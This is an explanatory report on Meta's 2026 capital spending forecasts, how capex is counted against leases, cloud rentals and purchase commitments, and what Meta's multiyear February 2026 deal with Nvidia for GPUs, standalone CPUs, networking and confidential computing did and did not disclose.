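# Meta's 2026 AI capital spending and the Nvidia chip deal

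## What is capital expenditure, and what does Meta buy with it?

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It expects to spend $135-145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on data centers for artificial intelligence and the chips inside them. In February 2026, the chip designer Nvidia announced a multiyear agreement to supply Meta with millions of AI chips. Both facts are easy to misread without a little accounting, because a company can buy a computer, lease it, rent time on it or order it for next year, and its accounts look different in each case.

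Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, which brought in $196.2 billion of the $201.0 billion total in 2025 (Meta, 2026). Most people use the apps for free, and advertisers pay for space among the posts. About 3.58 billion people used at least one of the apps on an average day in December 2025. Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price per ad. In 2025 the number of ads rose 12% and the average price rose 9%, which together account for the 22% growth in advertising revenue.

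Computing power helps Meta show more ads and charge more for them. Ranking models choose which posts and videos each person sees, and people who like what they see stay longer and see more ads. Other models predict which ads a person will respond to, and advertisers pay more for a better match. Meta also wants computing power for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its general-purpose AI models. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at most mental work. In October 2026, the Labs made a model named Muse Wonder available to the public. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, called it "our first frontier model" in the company's third-quarter results that month (Meta, 2026). A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.

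### Chips, training and power

A data center is a building full of servers, which are computers without screens that work for users elsewhere. An ordinary server runs on a CPU, a general-purpose processor that is good at varied work that has to happen in order, such as running the operating system, fetching data, and determining which step comes next. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers in enormous grids. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip called a GPU can do thousands of them at once. Chipmakers first designed GPUs to draw graphics, which also takes many independent calculations. An AI server usually has both kinds of chip, with the CPU preparing the work and passing it to the GPUs.

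Engineers set a model's parameters during training. The model makes a prediction on some data, the software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over a vast amount of text, images or user behavior. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so thousands of GPUs split the work and continually exchange results. The networking equipment this requires is a significant part of the cost.

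Inference is the use of a trained model to answer a question, rank a feed or choose an ad. A single request takes little computation compared with training, but a company with billions of daily users has to handle an enormous number of requests, and the work continues for as long as the model is in use.

Companies describe the largest data centers by the electrical power they can draw, because power limits how many chips can run at once. The usual unit is the gigawatt, which is one billion watts. If a GPU drew 2,000 watts, including its share of the cooling and networking, one gigawatt would run 500,000 of them. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should eventually be able to draw up to 5 gigawatts. A Bloomberg analysis carried by invest24 equated that with the demand of roughly 4 million American homes.

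### One $100 server in Meta's accounts

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as land, buildings, servers and chips. A company deducts the full cost of ordinary expenses, such as salaries and electricity, from its profit in the year they arise, but it spreads the cost of buildings, servers and chips over the years it expects to use them.

Suppose Meta buys a server for $100 in cash on January 1. Meta records the $100 as an investing outflow in its cash flow statement, which tracks money in and out. That $100 is the capex. On the balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes, cash falls by $100 and property rises by $100, so its total assets stay the same. The purchase doesn't yet affect the income statement, which subtracts costs from revenue to get profit.

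The cost appears on the income statement as depreciation, the yearly share of an asset's price that a company charges against profit over the asset's expected life. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the estimated life of certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, according to its results for 2024 (Meta, 2025). Over that life, depreciation on a $100 server is $18.18 a year for five years and $9.09 for the last half-year. Meta makes no further payment for the server in those years because it paid the full price at the start.

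The company has to judge how long its equipment will last. With a life of five years, the same server would cost $20 a year, and profit would be lower. Meta estimated that its change to the assumed life would cut depreciation for 2025 by about $2.9 billion. Capex is more reliable in this respect because it records payments, which don't depend on how long the company assumes the equipment will last.

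Free cash flow includes these payments. Meta defines it as cash from operations minus purchases of property and equipment and principal payments on finance leases. The purchased server lowers it by $100 in the first year and by nothing afterwards. In 2025, Meta had $115.8 billion of operating cash flow and $72.2 billion of capex, which left $43.6 billion of free cash flow. Meta cautions that it cannot spend this cash as it likes. Dividends, for example, still have to come out of it.

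A finance lease is a lease that accountants treat as a purchase, for example because the user keeps the asset at the end or uses it for most of its life. If Meta leases the server on those terms, it might repay $25 of the server's price (the principal) each year for four years, plus interest. Meta records the full $100 on its balance sheet at once, as an asset with a matching debt, and depreciates the server as before. But its capex includes only the $25 of principal repaid each year, not the interest.

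Any other lease is an operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rent. Meta records the rent as an expense, uses the server, and later returns it. Renting from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing time in its own data centers, affects profit and cash in much the same way. A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for goods or services later. It normally appears only in the notes to the accounts until the goods arrive or Meta pays.

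The table compares the first year of each arrangement, leaving interest and tax aside. The rents are invented, like the server.

| Arrangement | Capex | Change in free cash flow | Cost charged against profit | Balance sheet at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy for $100 in cash | $100 | -$100 | $18.18 | Server worth $81.82 |
| Finance lease, $25 of principal a year for four years | $25 | -$25 | $18.18 | Server worth $81.82, debt of $75 |
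| Operating lease, $25 a year for two years | $0 | -$25 | $25 | Right to use the server and a lease debt, about $25 each |
| Cloud rental, $25 a year | $0 | -$25 | $25 | Nothing |
| Order for delivery and payment next year | $0 | $0 | $0 | Nothing (a note only) |

So a company that switches from buying computers to renting them will report lower capex with no less computing power. The rent will still reduce its free cash flow, and its first-year profit may fall more than if it had bought the machines. Comparisons between Meta and another company, or between two years at Meta, are easily misleading if the mix of owning and renting differs.

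### What Meta's figure counts

Meta's capex is the sum of two lines in its cash flow statement. In 2025 it paid $69.7 billion for property and equipment and $2.5 billion in finance-lease principal, a total of $72.2 billion. The statement has no separate line for AI, so the total includes servers that train Muse Wonder, servers that store photographs, and any offices Meta builds.

The property Meta has accumulated gives a better idea of what the money buys. At the end of March 2026, Meta held property that had cost $256.3 billion before depreciation, according to its quarterly report (Meta, 2026). Servers and network equipment made up $106.0 billion of that, finished buildings $58.8 billion, and land only $3.7 billion. Another $61.0 billion was construction in progress, mostly unfinished data centers, network infrastructure and servers. Companies begin to depreciate an asset when it is ready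 for use, so most of that $61.0 billion had not yet reduced Meta's profit. Assets under finance leases made up $8.8 billion, and the rest was improvements to leased premises and other equipment.

Meta depreciates its servers much faster than its buildings. Servers and network equipment made up about two-fifths of its property by cost, but accounted for $4.4 billion of the $5.7 billion in depreciation for the quarter.

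Capex counts equipment when Meta pays for it, which can be after the equipment arrives. At the end of March, Meta had $16.0 billion of property on its books that it had not yet paid for. Three months earlier the amount was $9.3 billion, according to filing data tabulated by the website edgar.tools.

### What the figure leaves out

The first large cost that capex leaves out is rented cloud capacity. In its third-quarter 2025 results, Meta (2025) told investors that it would meet its growing need for computing power both by building capacity and by contracting with cloud providers. It counts what it builds as capex and its cloud bills as expenses. Meta's January 2026 outlook listed "third-party cloud spend" among the infrastructure costs behind its forecast of $162-169 billion in total expenses, which is separate from its capex forecast. Adding the two forecasts together would count some equipment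 twice, because expenses include depreciation on past capex.

Rent on operating leases stays out as well. At the end of 2025 Meta owed $25.2 billion on operating leases that had already begun.

Meta will also rent buildings that outside partners own. In October 2025 it entered a venture to develop the Louisiana campus, at an estimated cost of $27 billion, and kept a 20% stake. Meta concluded that it does not control the decisions that matter most to the venture's finances, so it keeps the campus off its balance sheet. It records its stake as an investment in another company, and it will pay rent from 2029, when the leases start. Servers that Meta buys and installs there would still count as its capex. Meta can also take a project off its books before construction is finished. In March 2026 it approved a plan to contribute $1.48 billion of data center assets, mostly land and unfinished construction,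 to a third party that will develop the sites with it.

The last big omission from capital expenditure is everything Meta has signed for but not yet received. Its note on *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) lists $182.9 billion in leases that had not yet begun at the end of March, and $237.7 billion in non-cancelable contracts for cloud capacity, servers, data centers and consumer devices. By the October filing, the contracts had reached $454.52 billion, a figure also reported in Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026). The leases had grown to $355.7 billion, with start dates as late as 2036, according to *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. About $121.4 billion of the contracted payments are due in 2027.

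These sums are much larger than a year's capex, but only part of them will become capex. An order for servers counts when Meta pays for it. Cloud contracts never count, and neither do contracts to buy electricity or manufacture smart glasses, both of which 金融界 lists among the uses of the money. A lease counts only if it qualifies as a finance lease, and then only as Meta repays the principal. Meta does not say in the March note how much of the $182.9 billion is for finance leases.

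Capex is also narrower than "AI spending" in the everyday sense. Oman Observer's *Meta forecasts spending of $115 billion this year* (2026) mentioned the hiring of AI researchers alongside the capex forecast, but Meta counts their pay as an expense. Employee pay is the second-largest cause of the growth in expenses that Meta expects in 2026. Capex also excludes the $18.3 billion Meta spent in 2025 on shares in companies that do not trade on a stock exchange.

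### The baseline: 2022 to 2025

Meta's capex, which by its definition includes principal payments on finance leases, was about $32 billion in 2022. It fell to about $28 billion in 2023, rose to $39.2 billion in 2024, and then rose 84% to $72.2 billion in 2025. Revenue grew much more slowly, so capex increased from 24% of revenue in 2024 to 36% in 2025. Depreciation and amortization (the equivalent charge for assets such as patents) totaled $18.6 billion in 2025, about a quarter of that year's capex, so most of the cost of the new equipment will reduce profit in later years.

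## How much is Meta spending in 2026, and why did the forecast rise?

Meta's latest forecast, from October 21, 2026, is for $135-145 billion of capex in 2026. It had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49-59 billion for the fourth quarter. Meta has never spent more than $34.9 billion in a quarter. The forecast has risen since January, when $135 billion was the top of the range rather than the bottom.

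### The forecast, version by version

A company's "guidance" is its published forecast of its own results or spending, usually given as a range. Meta revises its guidance when it reports its quarterly results.

| Date | Guidance for 2026 capex | Midpoint | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2025 | Dollar growth "notably larger" than in 2025 | No figure | Computing needs had grown, even since the previous quarter |
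| January 28, 2026 | $115-135 billion | $125 billion | More investment in Meta Superintelligence Labs and the core business |
| April 29, 2026 | $125-145 billion | $135 billion | Higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, data center costs for later years |
| July 29, 2026 | $130-145 billion | $137.5 billion | A clearer view, with less of the year left |
| October 21, 2026 | $135-145 billion | $140 billion | Continued funding of existing operations and newer AI work |

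The October 2025 statement gave no figure for 2026, but a rough minimum can be estimated. Meta (2025) then expected capex of $70-72 billion in 2025, up $31-33 billion from $39.2 billion in 2024. The same increase again would have taken 2026 capex to $101-105 billion, and "notably larger" growth meant a higher figure. Investors had already had a milder warning in July 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that Meta expected to keep spending heavily through 2026.

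Meta gave its first range for 2026 spending in January, $43-63 billion above the $72.2 billion it had spent in 2025. It attributed the increase to investment in the Labs and in its core business of apps and the advertising on them, and did not mention prices.

Most of the increase over 2025 was already in that first range. The midpoint of the current guidance is $67.8 billion above the 2025 total. The January midpoint accounts for $52.8 billion of this, the April revision for $10 billion, and the July and October revisions together for $5 billion.

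In April, Meta raised both ends of its forecast range by $10 billion. In July and October it raised only the bottom, by $5 billion each time, so the most it expects to spend is still the $145 billion it gave investors in April. Meta's shares fell more than 6% in after-hours trading following the April report, according to WTOP (2026), and rose after the October report.

### Higher prices or more computers?

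Meta (2026) gave two reasons for April's $10 billion increase. The larger was "higher component pricing", and the smaller was additional data center costs "to support future year capacity". Components are the parts that go into servers and networks, such as processors, memory chips and cables. Meta did not single out any component in the release or put a dollar figure on either reason. But if the two reasons cover the whole increase, component prices must account for more than $5 billion of it.

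By Meta's own account, the extra $10 billion buys little or no additional computing power in 2026. If the price of a $100 server rises to $110, Meta spends $10 more for the same computing power. The data centers for future years will add capacity, but only after 2026.

In April, Meta raised its 2026 capex forecast even though its quarterly capex had just fallen, from $22.1 billion at the end of 2025 to $19.8 billion. The increase came entirely from higher expected costs for the rest of the year.

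On the call that day, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, gave analysts a different emphasis. She explained the higher spending by saying "we have continued to underestimate our compute [computing power] needs", even while Meta was adding capacity quickly (Fortune, 2026). The release is probably the better guide to the $10 billion increase, because in it Meta ranked the causes of that specific change. Li's remark fits the smaller cause, the data centers for later years, so the Fortune article alone would give the impression that the forecast rose mainly because Meta had decided to buy more machines.

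The idea that Meta underestimated its computing needs also fits its large spending on rented cloud capacity, which doesn't appear in capex, because a company that wants to catch up within months has to rent. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), an analyst asked Li when Meta's own infrastructure would reduce its need for rented capacity. Li replied that Meta was still investing heavily in data centers it owns or leases, but that much of this capacity would come online in future years. Meta was signing cloud contracts to get more computing power in 2026 and 2027.

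The price increases and the shortage of capacity probably have a common cause. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li told analysts that the industry had built too little capacity for the growth in AI adoption and that its supply chains still had to expand. Zuckerberg added that Meta was getting many offers for its computing power at "a significant premium" over what it had paid. If Meta could resell capacity at a profit, buyers in July, including Meta, were presumably paying more than Meta had paid earlier.

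The July revision is harder to attribute to either cause. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore, asked Li whether it came from rising input costs or faster building. Li chose neither, saying Meta had narrowed the range because it had three more months of information and fewer months ahead of it.

This answer is believable but incomplete, because better information could just as well have lowered the top of the range, which Meta left unchanged. Payments alone can't have made the low outcomes unrealistic, since Meta had spent $50.9 billion by the end of June, or 35-39% of the full-year range. The better information presumably came from its orders and construction schedules, which would reflect both prices and quantities.

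Meta's explanation in October was even vaguer. EconoTimes' *Meta's $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts' Average* (2026) reports that Meta planned to keep funding its established business and newer AI efforts, which was also true in January. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, treats the revision as a slight tweak, and that seems right. Meta had made the same kind of change a year earlier. In October 2025, it raised the bottom of its 2025 range from $66 billion to $70 billion and kept the top at $72 billion. It spent $72.2 billion that year, slightly above the range.

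### What the fourth quarter has to hold

Meta's capex has grown sharply year over year in every quarter of 2026. The fourth-quarter figure below is the full-year guidance minus the $85.8 billion Meta spent from January to September.

| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $13.7 billion | $19.8 billion | +45% |
| Second | $17.0 billion | $31.1 billion | +83% |
| Third | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion | +80% |
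| Fourth | $22.1 billion | $49.2-59.2 billion (implied) | +122% to +167% |
| Full year | $72.2 billion | $135-145 billion (guidance) | +87% to +101% |

Meta has to spend 41% more in the fourth quarter than in the third to reach the bottom of its forecast range, and 70% more to reach the top. That would be an increase of $14-24 billion. Its largest quarter-to-quarter increase since 2024 was $11.2 billion, between the first and second quarters of 2026.

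Meta's current guidance requires the fourth quarter to make up 36-41% of 2026 capex. That seems more plausible given 2024, when the fourth quarter made up 38% of the annual total, though Meta was spending roughly a quarter as much then. Capex rose 61% between the third and fourth quarters of that year, from $9.2 billion to $14.8 billion. In 2025 the spending was more even, and the fourth quarter made up 31%.

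Some of the fourth-quarter payments may also be for equipment that Meta already has. The value of Meta's property after depreciation rose by $49.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the end-of-June balance sheet in its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026). Adding back $12.4 billion of depreciation and amortization gives an estimate of about $62 billion of new property. Meta paid $49.1 billion for property and equipment over the same six months, so payments had fallen behind by an estimated $13 billion.

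Finance leases, which Meta pays off over several years, and unpaid bills each explain part of the roughly $13 billion gap. Meta's accounts payable, the money it owes suppliers of all kinds, rose from $8.9 billion to $15.9 billion in those six months. Capex counts equipment when Meta pays for it, so unpaid bills for equipment delivered before July add to capex in the second half.

The same rule could reduce the 2026 total. If a supplier delivers late or Meta pays a large invoice in January instead of December, the money counts toward 2027. Meta could then fall several billion dollars below its range without changing its plans.

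Analysts expected Meta's 2026 capex to land in the middle of the forecast range. Shortly before the October results, their average forecast was about $140 billion, Gerut reports, citing Visible Alpha, an S&P Global service that collects analysts' forecasts. That average had risen by more than $14 billion since April, and it implies fourth-quarter capex of about $54 billion. Free cash flow was already slightly negative in the third quarter, when capex was $34.9 billion.

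### Why the total-expense forecast is a different number

Meta also forecasts total expenses, which include depreciation but not capex itself. In January it forecast $115-135 billion for capex and $162-169 billion for expenses. In April it raised the capex range to $125-145 billion and left the expense range unchanged. In July it raised the low end of both ranges, making them $130-145 billion and $165-169 billion.

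The April revision shows why the capex and expense forecasts move separately. Suppose the whole extra $10 billion went on servers that started work on October 1. Spread over 5.5 years, the cost is $1.82 billion a year, so Meta would deduct about $0.45 billion from its 2026 profit. Money spent on an unfinished data center would not reduce profit yet. Meta's expense forecast is a range $7 billion wide, so it can stay the same despite amounts like these. The delay between spending money and deducting it from profit also explains how Meta's January release could forecast both a huge increase in capex and a higher operating profit than in 2025.

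Expenses can rise for reasons unrelated to data centers. In July, Meta raised the bottom of its expense range to include $2.4 billion of legal charges, which are not capex. Its second-quarter expenses were 55% higher than a year earlier. Li attributed the increase to employee pay, infrastructure, legal costs and "third-party AI token costs", which are fees for using other companies' AI models, priced by the token (a short piece of text). The quarter's expenses also included $1.18 billion of severance pay for employees laid off in May.

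Meta's July release forecast capex of $130-145 billion and total expenses of $165-169 billion for 2026. A Visible Alpha note of August 2026 gives $165-169 billion as capex, almost certainly because it used the figure for total expenses. Visible Alpha's own October average of about $140 billion makes sense only as a capex figure within the lower range.

Meta's 2026 expenses may exceed the $165-169 billion range it forecast in July, though this doesn't change its capex forecast. Meta reported third-quarter expenses of $51.6 billion, including a $9.89 billion charge for an agreement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. That brought the nine-month total to $127.1 billion, so Meta would have to keep fourth-quarter expenses to $37.9-41.9 billion to stay within the range. Even without the charge, third-quarter expenses were $41.7 billion, which would leave almost no room for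 growth.

### How Meta compares with the rest of the industry

Meta's increase is very large but typical of its industry. Alphabet and Microsoft are also competing to develop the most advanced models, and Gerut reports a Visible Alpha estimate that capex on technology infrastructure will rise 96%, from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. At the midpoint of its guidance, Meta's capex would rise 94%. If the industry total includes Meta, its share is about 18% in both years.

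Meta's share of the computing power may be larger than its share of the capex, because it also rents servers. Cloud providers count the purchase of those servers as their own capex, so some of other companies' data center spending will pay for machines that Meta uses.

The industry total also makes the April explanation more convincing. When an industry nearly doubles its spending in one year, and much of that money goes to similar parts from suppliers who cannot expand as fast, the parts get more expensive. Meta cannot avoid the higher prices through better planning, and although it could avoid them by waiting, Li told analysts in July that the company considers near-term capacity more valuable than later capacity.

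### What Meta has said about 2027

In July 2026, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley mentioned public talk of doubling capacity in 2027 and asked Li for any early comments on that year's capex. Li declined to give a specific outlook, saying that infrastructure planning was "highly dynamic" and that even the 2026 range covered several possible outcomes.

Meta currently plans to add as much computing capacity as possible in both 2026 and 2027. On the follow-up call, Li was confident that Meta would find good uses for everything it is building in those two years, from training models to ranking posts, and expected computing power to stay scarce "for the foreseeable future". Meta is less sure about 2028 and later, so it wants to build the data centers and networks for those years first and decide on the servers when it can see how many people are using its AI products.

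It makes financial sense for Meta to put up the building early and order the servers late. A building takes a long time to construct and stays useful through several generations of chips, whereas servers lose their value within a few years. Waiting to order servers also means Meta can leave some of the space empty. But this flexibility applies mostly from 2028, because Meta has already committed to $121.4 billion of payments due in 2027, not all of which are capex.

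Two rough calculations, neither of them a forecast by Meta, suggest what the company might spend in 2027. If Meta only maintained the pace that its guidance implies for the fourth quarter of 2026, it would spend $197-237 billion over the following year. Visible Alpha expects capex for the whole industry to rise 52% in 2027, to $1.2 trillion, and the same percentage increase would take Meta from $140 billion to about $213 billion.

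Multiplying fourth-quarter capex by four to estimate the next year's total has given too low a figure for the past two years. The result was $59 billion for 2025, when Meta spent $72.2 billion, and $89 billion for 2026, when Meta expects to spend at least $135 billion. The estimate for 2027 could be too high if late payments for earlier deliveries inflate capex in the fourth quarter of 2026. Capex also fell in the first quarter of both 2025 and 2026 before rising again, so a drop in early 2027 would not by itself mean that Meta was cutting back.

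## What did Meta agree to buy from Nvidia?

On February 17, 2026, Nvidia announced that Meta would deploy millions of Nvidia GPUs over several years, along with Nvidia's CPUs, network switches and technology for processing private data. The GPUs come from the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia was already selling in volume, and its successor, Rubin, which had not yet shipped. Neither company published a contract, a price or a delivery schedule, and "millions" is the only quantity in the announcement.

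In its own, shorter statement, Meta (2026) described a "multi-year strategic partnership" but gave no chip numbers. It did not mention Blackwell or Grace, the Nvidia CPU that drew much of the press attention, and it did not use the words "buy", "order" or "purchase".

| Item | What it does | What the companies announced in February | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | Train and run AI models | Meta will deploy millions | How many of each, and when |
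| Grace CPUs without GPUs | Run databases and other ordinary software | The first large deployment of this kind | How many |
| Vera CPUs without GPUs | The same work, faster | A large deployment is possible in 2027 | Whether it happens |
| Spectrum-X Ethernet switches | Carry data between racks of servers | Meta has adopted them across its infrastructure | How many |
| Confidential Computing | Protects data while a chip works on it | Meta has adopted it for WhatsApp | Which other apps will use it |

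### Seventy-two GPUs in one rack

Nvidia sells many of its data center GPUs already built into racks, which are cabinets of servers that share power, cooling and cabling. Its main AI rack, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The rack is unusual because it uses NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection, with switches inside the rack that let any GPU send data directly to any other.

The direct links matter when many GPUs share one model. Suppose 72 GPUs each hold a slice of it. Producing each word of an answer takes many steps. In each step, every GPU calculates its part, and the GPUs then exchange results before any can start the next step. With a slow connection, very expensive chips would sit idle much of the time. NVLink is much faster than the network between racks, so engineers try to keep the most frequent exchanges inside a single rack.

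The Rubin version of the rack keeps the same layout but replaces Blackwell GPUs and Grace CPUs with Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs. On Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), eight days after the Meta announcement, chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors that the new platform could train one common type of model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell and cut the cost of generating text by up to ten times. These are Nvidia's own figures, and "up to" usually means the most favorable case. If they are roughly right, two million Rubin GPUs would do far more work than two million Blackwells, but nobody outside the two companies knows how Meta's order is split between them.

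The early deliveries were presumably almost all Blackwell. Nvidia had shipped its first Vera Rubin samples in the week of that call, and Kress expected production shipments in the second half of 2026. Nvidia's later announcements are a loose guide to when those shipments began, since a chip can be in production months before a finished rack reaches a customer. In March, Nvidia (2026) described seven Vera Rubin chips as in "full production". At the end of May, Nvidia (2026) described the platform as still "ramping into full production", and in its August results Nvidia (2026) called it "now in full production".

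"Millions" has to mean at least two million GPUs, enough to fill about 27,800 racks of 72. Meta won't necessarily own all of them. According to TechInformed's *Meta commits to millions of Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin GPUs*, Nvidia said the systems would go into both Meta's own data centers and those of Nvidia Cloud Partners, companies that rent out Nvidia hardware. Nvidia didn't disclose the split. Any GPUs that Meta rents from these partners wouldn't count toward its capex. Nvidia's announcement described deploying chips, so headlines such as Axios' *Meta to buy millions more chips from Nvidia* (2026) slightly overstate it. Axios also said the chips would go in Meta's American data centers, but neither company mentioned that limit.

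### CPUs without GPUs

Nvidia introduced Grace in 2023 as a companion for its AI chips. In an NVL72 rack, each Grace serves two GPUs. A standalone Grace server has no GPUs and competes with servers built on Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia called its work with Meta "the first large-scale Nvidia Grace-only deployment" (quoted in Bonifield, 2026, *Meta’s new deal with Nvidia buys up millions of AI chips*).

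Grace has 72 cores, each able to run its own program, and uses a design from the British company Arm. It appeals to Meta because it uses little power. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's business with the largest data center operators, said Grace could do some common jobs, such as running databases, on half the power, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Meta will deploy standalone Nvidia Grace CPUs in production* reports that he also said Meta was getting up to twice the performance per watt on certain work. The two claims are equivalent, since doing a job on half the power doubles the performance per watt.

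The evidence for that saving is thin. Nvidia advertises the same factor of two on its Grace product page, and Meta promised only "substantial improvements in performance per watt" from the partnership as a whole. Even a smaller saving would be useful, because any power a database server doesn't need can go to a GPU.

Much of the work behind Facebook and Instagram doesn't need a GPU. When someone opens the app, servers look up whom that person follows, fetch posts, and check which ads the person has already seen. These jobs involve a lot of searching and branching and relatively little arithmetic. Buck's examples of standalone CPU work, databases and data processing, were of this kind.

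AI agents add another kind of CPU work. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools. Suppose a user asks one to fix a fault in a program:

1. A GPU runs the model, which writes a correction and asks to test it.
2. A CPU opens a sandbox, an isolated space where a program can't damage anything else, and runs the corrected program there.
3. The test results go back to the GPU, and the model reads them and decides what to try next.

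The cycle may repeat dozens of times, and a GPU is little help with the second step. Joe DeLaere of Nvidia made this point in an October interview with Dotson (2026), *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*, explaining that agents have to execute code, process data and run evaluations between calls to the model. The 36 CPUs in an NVL72 already have to keep 72 GPUs supplied, so a company with many agents needs more CPUs elsewhere.

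Nvidia's answer is a rack that contains only CPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs*, it holds 256 Vera CPUs, with 22,528 cores in total. Nvidia says the rack can run 22,500 separate environments at once, or about one per core. In Nvidia's own tests, Vera was 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as Grace at jobs such as compiling programs and analyzing data.

Standalone CPUs have uses beyond inference, so Axios oversimplified when it read them as a sign of a shift from training to inference. Nvidia also markets its CPU racks for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. CPUs run the practice environments and evaluate the results. Meta's statement covered both training and inference, and the database work that Buck described is neither.

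Press reports were most often wrong about how many CPUs Meta would take and how firmly it had decided. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) described millions of Vera Rubin GPUs and "a similar number" of Grace CPUs. Bonifield also applied "millions" to the CPUs. Nvidia announced millions of GPUs, including both Blackwells and Rubins, but gave no number for the standalone CPUs.

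Many CPUs will come inside the GPU racks anyway. NVL72 racks have one CPU for every two GPUs, so two million GPUs in those racks would come with a million CPUs. But that is half the number of GPUs, and the CPUs in the Rubin racks are Veras.

In February, Meta and Nvidia said only that large deployments of Vera CPUs without GPUs could begin in 2027. Meta had already tried Vera on its own, with results that Buck called "very promising". But SiliconANGLE reported that Meta would deploy Vera from 2027, and The Decoder's *Nvidia lands massive Meta deal and pushes into CPU market* listed standalone Vera CPUs among the chips that Meta had "committed to purchasing". Burke's (2026) *Will NVIDIA’s Meta Deal Ignite a CPU Supercycle?* more accurately described the plan as "a roadmap".

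### The network between racks

Spectrum-X is Nvidia's equipment for connecting the racks that work together on a large training run. It uses a version of Ethernet adapted for AI. Ethernet is the standard that also connects office computers.

The changes deal with congestion. An ordinary Ethernet network usually sends all the data in a transfer along one path, which works well when thousands of small transfers are spread across the network. But GPUs in training all finish a step at about the same moment and then send very large amounts of data at once, so two large transfers can end up on the same path while another path is empty. Since no GPU can continue until the last results arrive, one congested path can hold up the whole run. Spectrum-X switches spread each transfer over many paths according to how busy they are, and the network card at the receiving end puts the pieces back in order.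 The equipment also signals senders to slow down before congestion builds up.

Meta runs these switches with its own software, the Facebook Open Switching System, so it can manage them like the rest of its network. Four months before the February deal, Nvidia (2025) had announced that Meta and Oracle would use Spectrum-X switches in their AI data centers.

SiliconANGLE also listed InfiniBand, a separate networking technology that Nvidia sells. Meta named only Spectrum-X in its statement, as did Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, when he summarized the deal for investors on the February call.

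### Computing on private messages

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the phones in a conversation can read them. That gets in the way of AI features such as summarizing unread messages, because a capable model is too large for a phone and a server can't read the encrypted text. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before working on it. An administrator or intruder who controls the server could then read it.

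Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside an area of memory that nothing else on the machine can read, including the operating system. The chip then issues a signed report identifying the software inside that area. The user's phone checks the report and, if the software is the approved version, opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The software decrypts the messages, runs the model and encrypts the reply only inside that area. Nvidia's role is to extend this protection to the GPU, which runs the model. Otherwise the messages would lose it on their way from the CPU to the GPU.

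Meta described the technology as "ensuring user data confidentiality and integrity", which is more than any hardware can guarantee. Users still have to trust that the chip has no exploitable flaw and that the approved software does only what it should. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Meta Expand AI Platform Alliance* (2026) called the arrangement "end-to-end encryption", but this blurs the difference between the two methods, because no server ever decrypts an end-to-end encrypted message.

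Confidential Computing is a feature of Nvidia's chips, so it probably adds little to the size of the order. SiliconANGLE reported that Meta would use it for Facebook and Instagram as well as WhatsApp, but Meta named only WhatsApp.

### What was new

Much of the February list continued what Meta was already doing. Meta had used Nvidia GPUs for at least a decade, according to CNBC's *Meta expands Nvidia deal to use millions of AI chips* (2026). In January 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would finish that year with more than 1.3 million GPUs. Two million or more over several years is a large increase on that total, but it is the same kind of purchase. Meta already accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026).

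The standalone CPUs were the main novelty, and both CNBC and Bloomberg highlighted them. Until then, Nvidia had been Meta's supplier for AI servers. With Grace, it also began to compete for the ordinary servers that run the rest of Meta's business. The announcement was also notable for covering a GPU generation that Nvidia hadn't yet begun to ship.

Nvidia also had reasons to publicize the deal, since Meta was developing its own chips and talking to Google about using Google's. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told Reuters that Nvidia probably wanted to show that it had kept a large business with Meta and was winning customers for its CPUs.

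### What the companies did not disclose

The often-repeated value of "tens of billions of dollars" is an estimate from outside the two companies. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at the consultancy Creative Strategies, told CNBC that the deal was "certainly in the tens of billions of dollars", though The Decoder reported his estimate as just "billions". The larger figure is plausible, since two million GPUs at $10,000 each would cost $20 billion, and Nvidia's newest GPUs sell for several times that price. Axios stated the estimate more firmly, reporting that Meta was "committing to spend tens of billions of dollars".

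HotHardware reported a rumor that the deal was worth more than $100 billion. The figure was based on Meta's capital spending rising from $72 billion in 2025 to as much as $135 billion in 2026, with most of the increase going to Nvidia. That increase is at most $63 billion, so it can't account for a $100 billion deal in a single year. The deal could total more than $100 billion over several years, but the rumor is not good evidence for that.

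It is also unknown how firmly the deal binds Meta. Reuters reported that Nvidia had "signed" a multiyear deal, so a contract probably exists. It could be a fixed order with penalties for canceling, or a framework under which Meta places smaller orders as it needs them. The two would affect Meta's future spending very differently, and Nvidia could have announced either in the same words.

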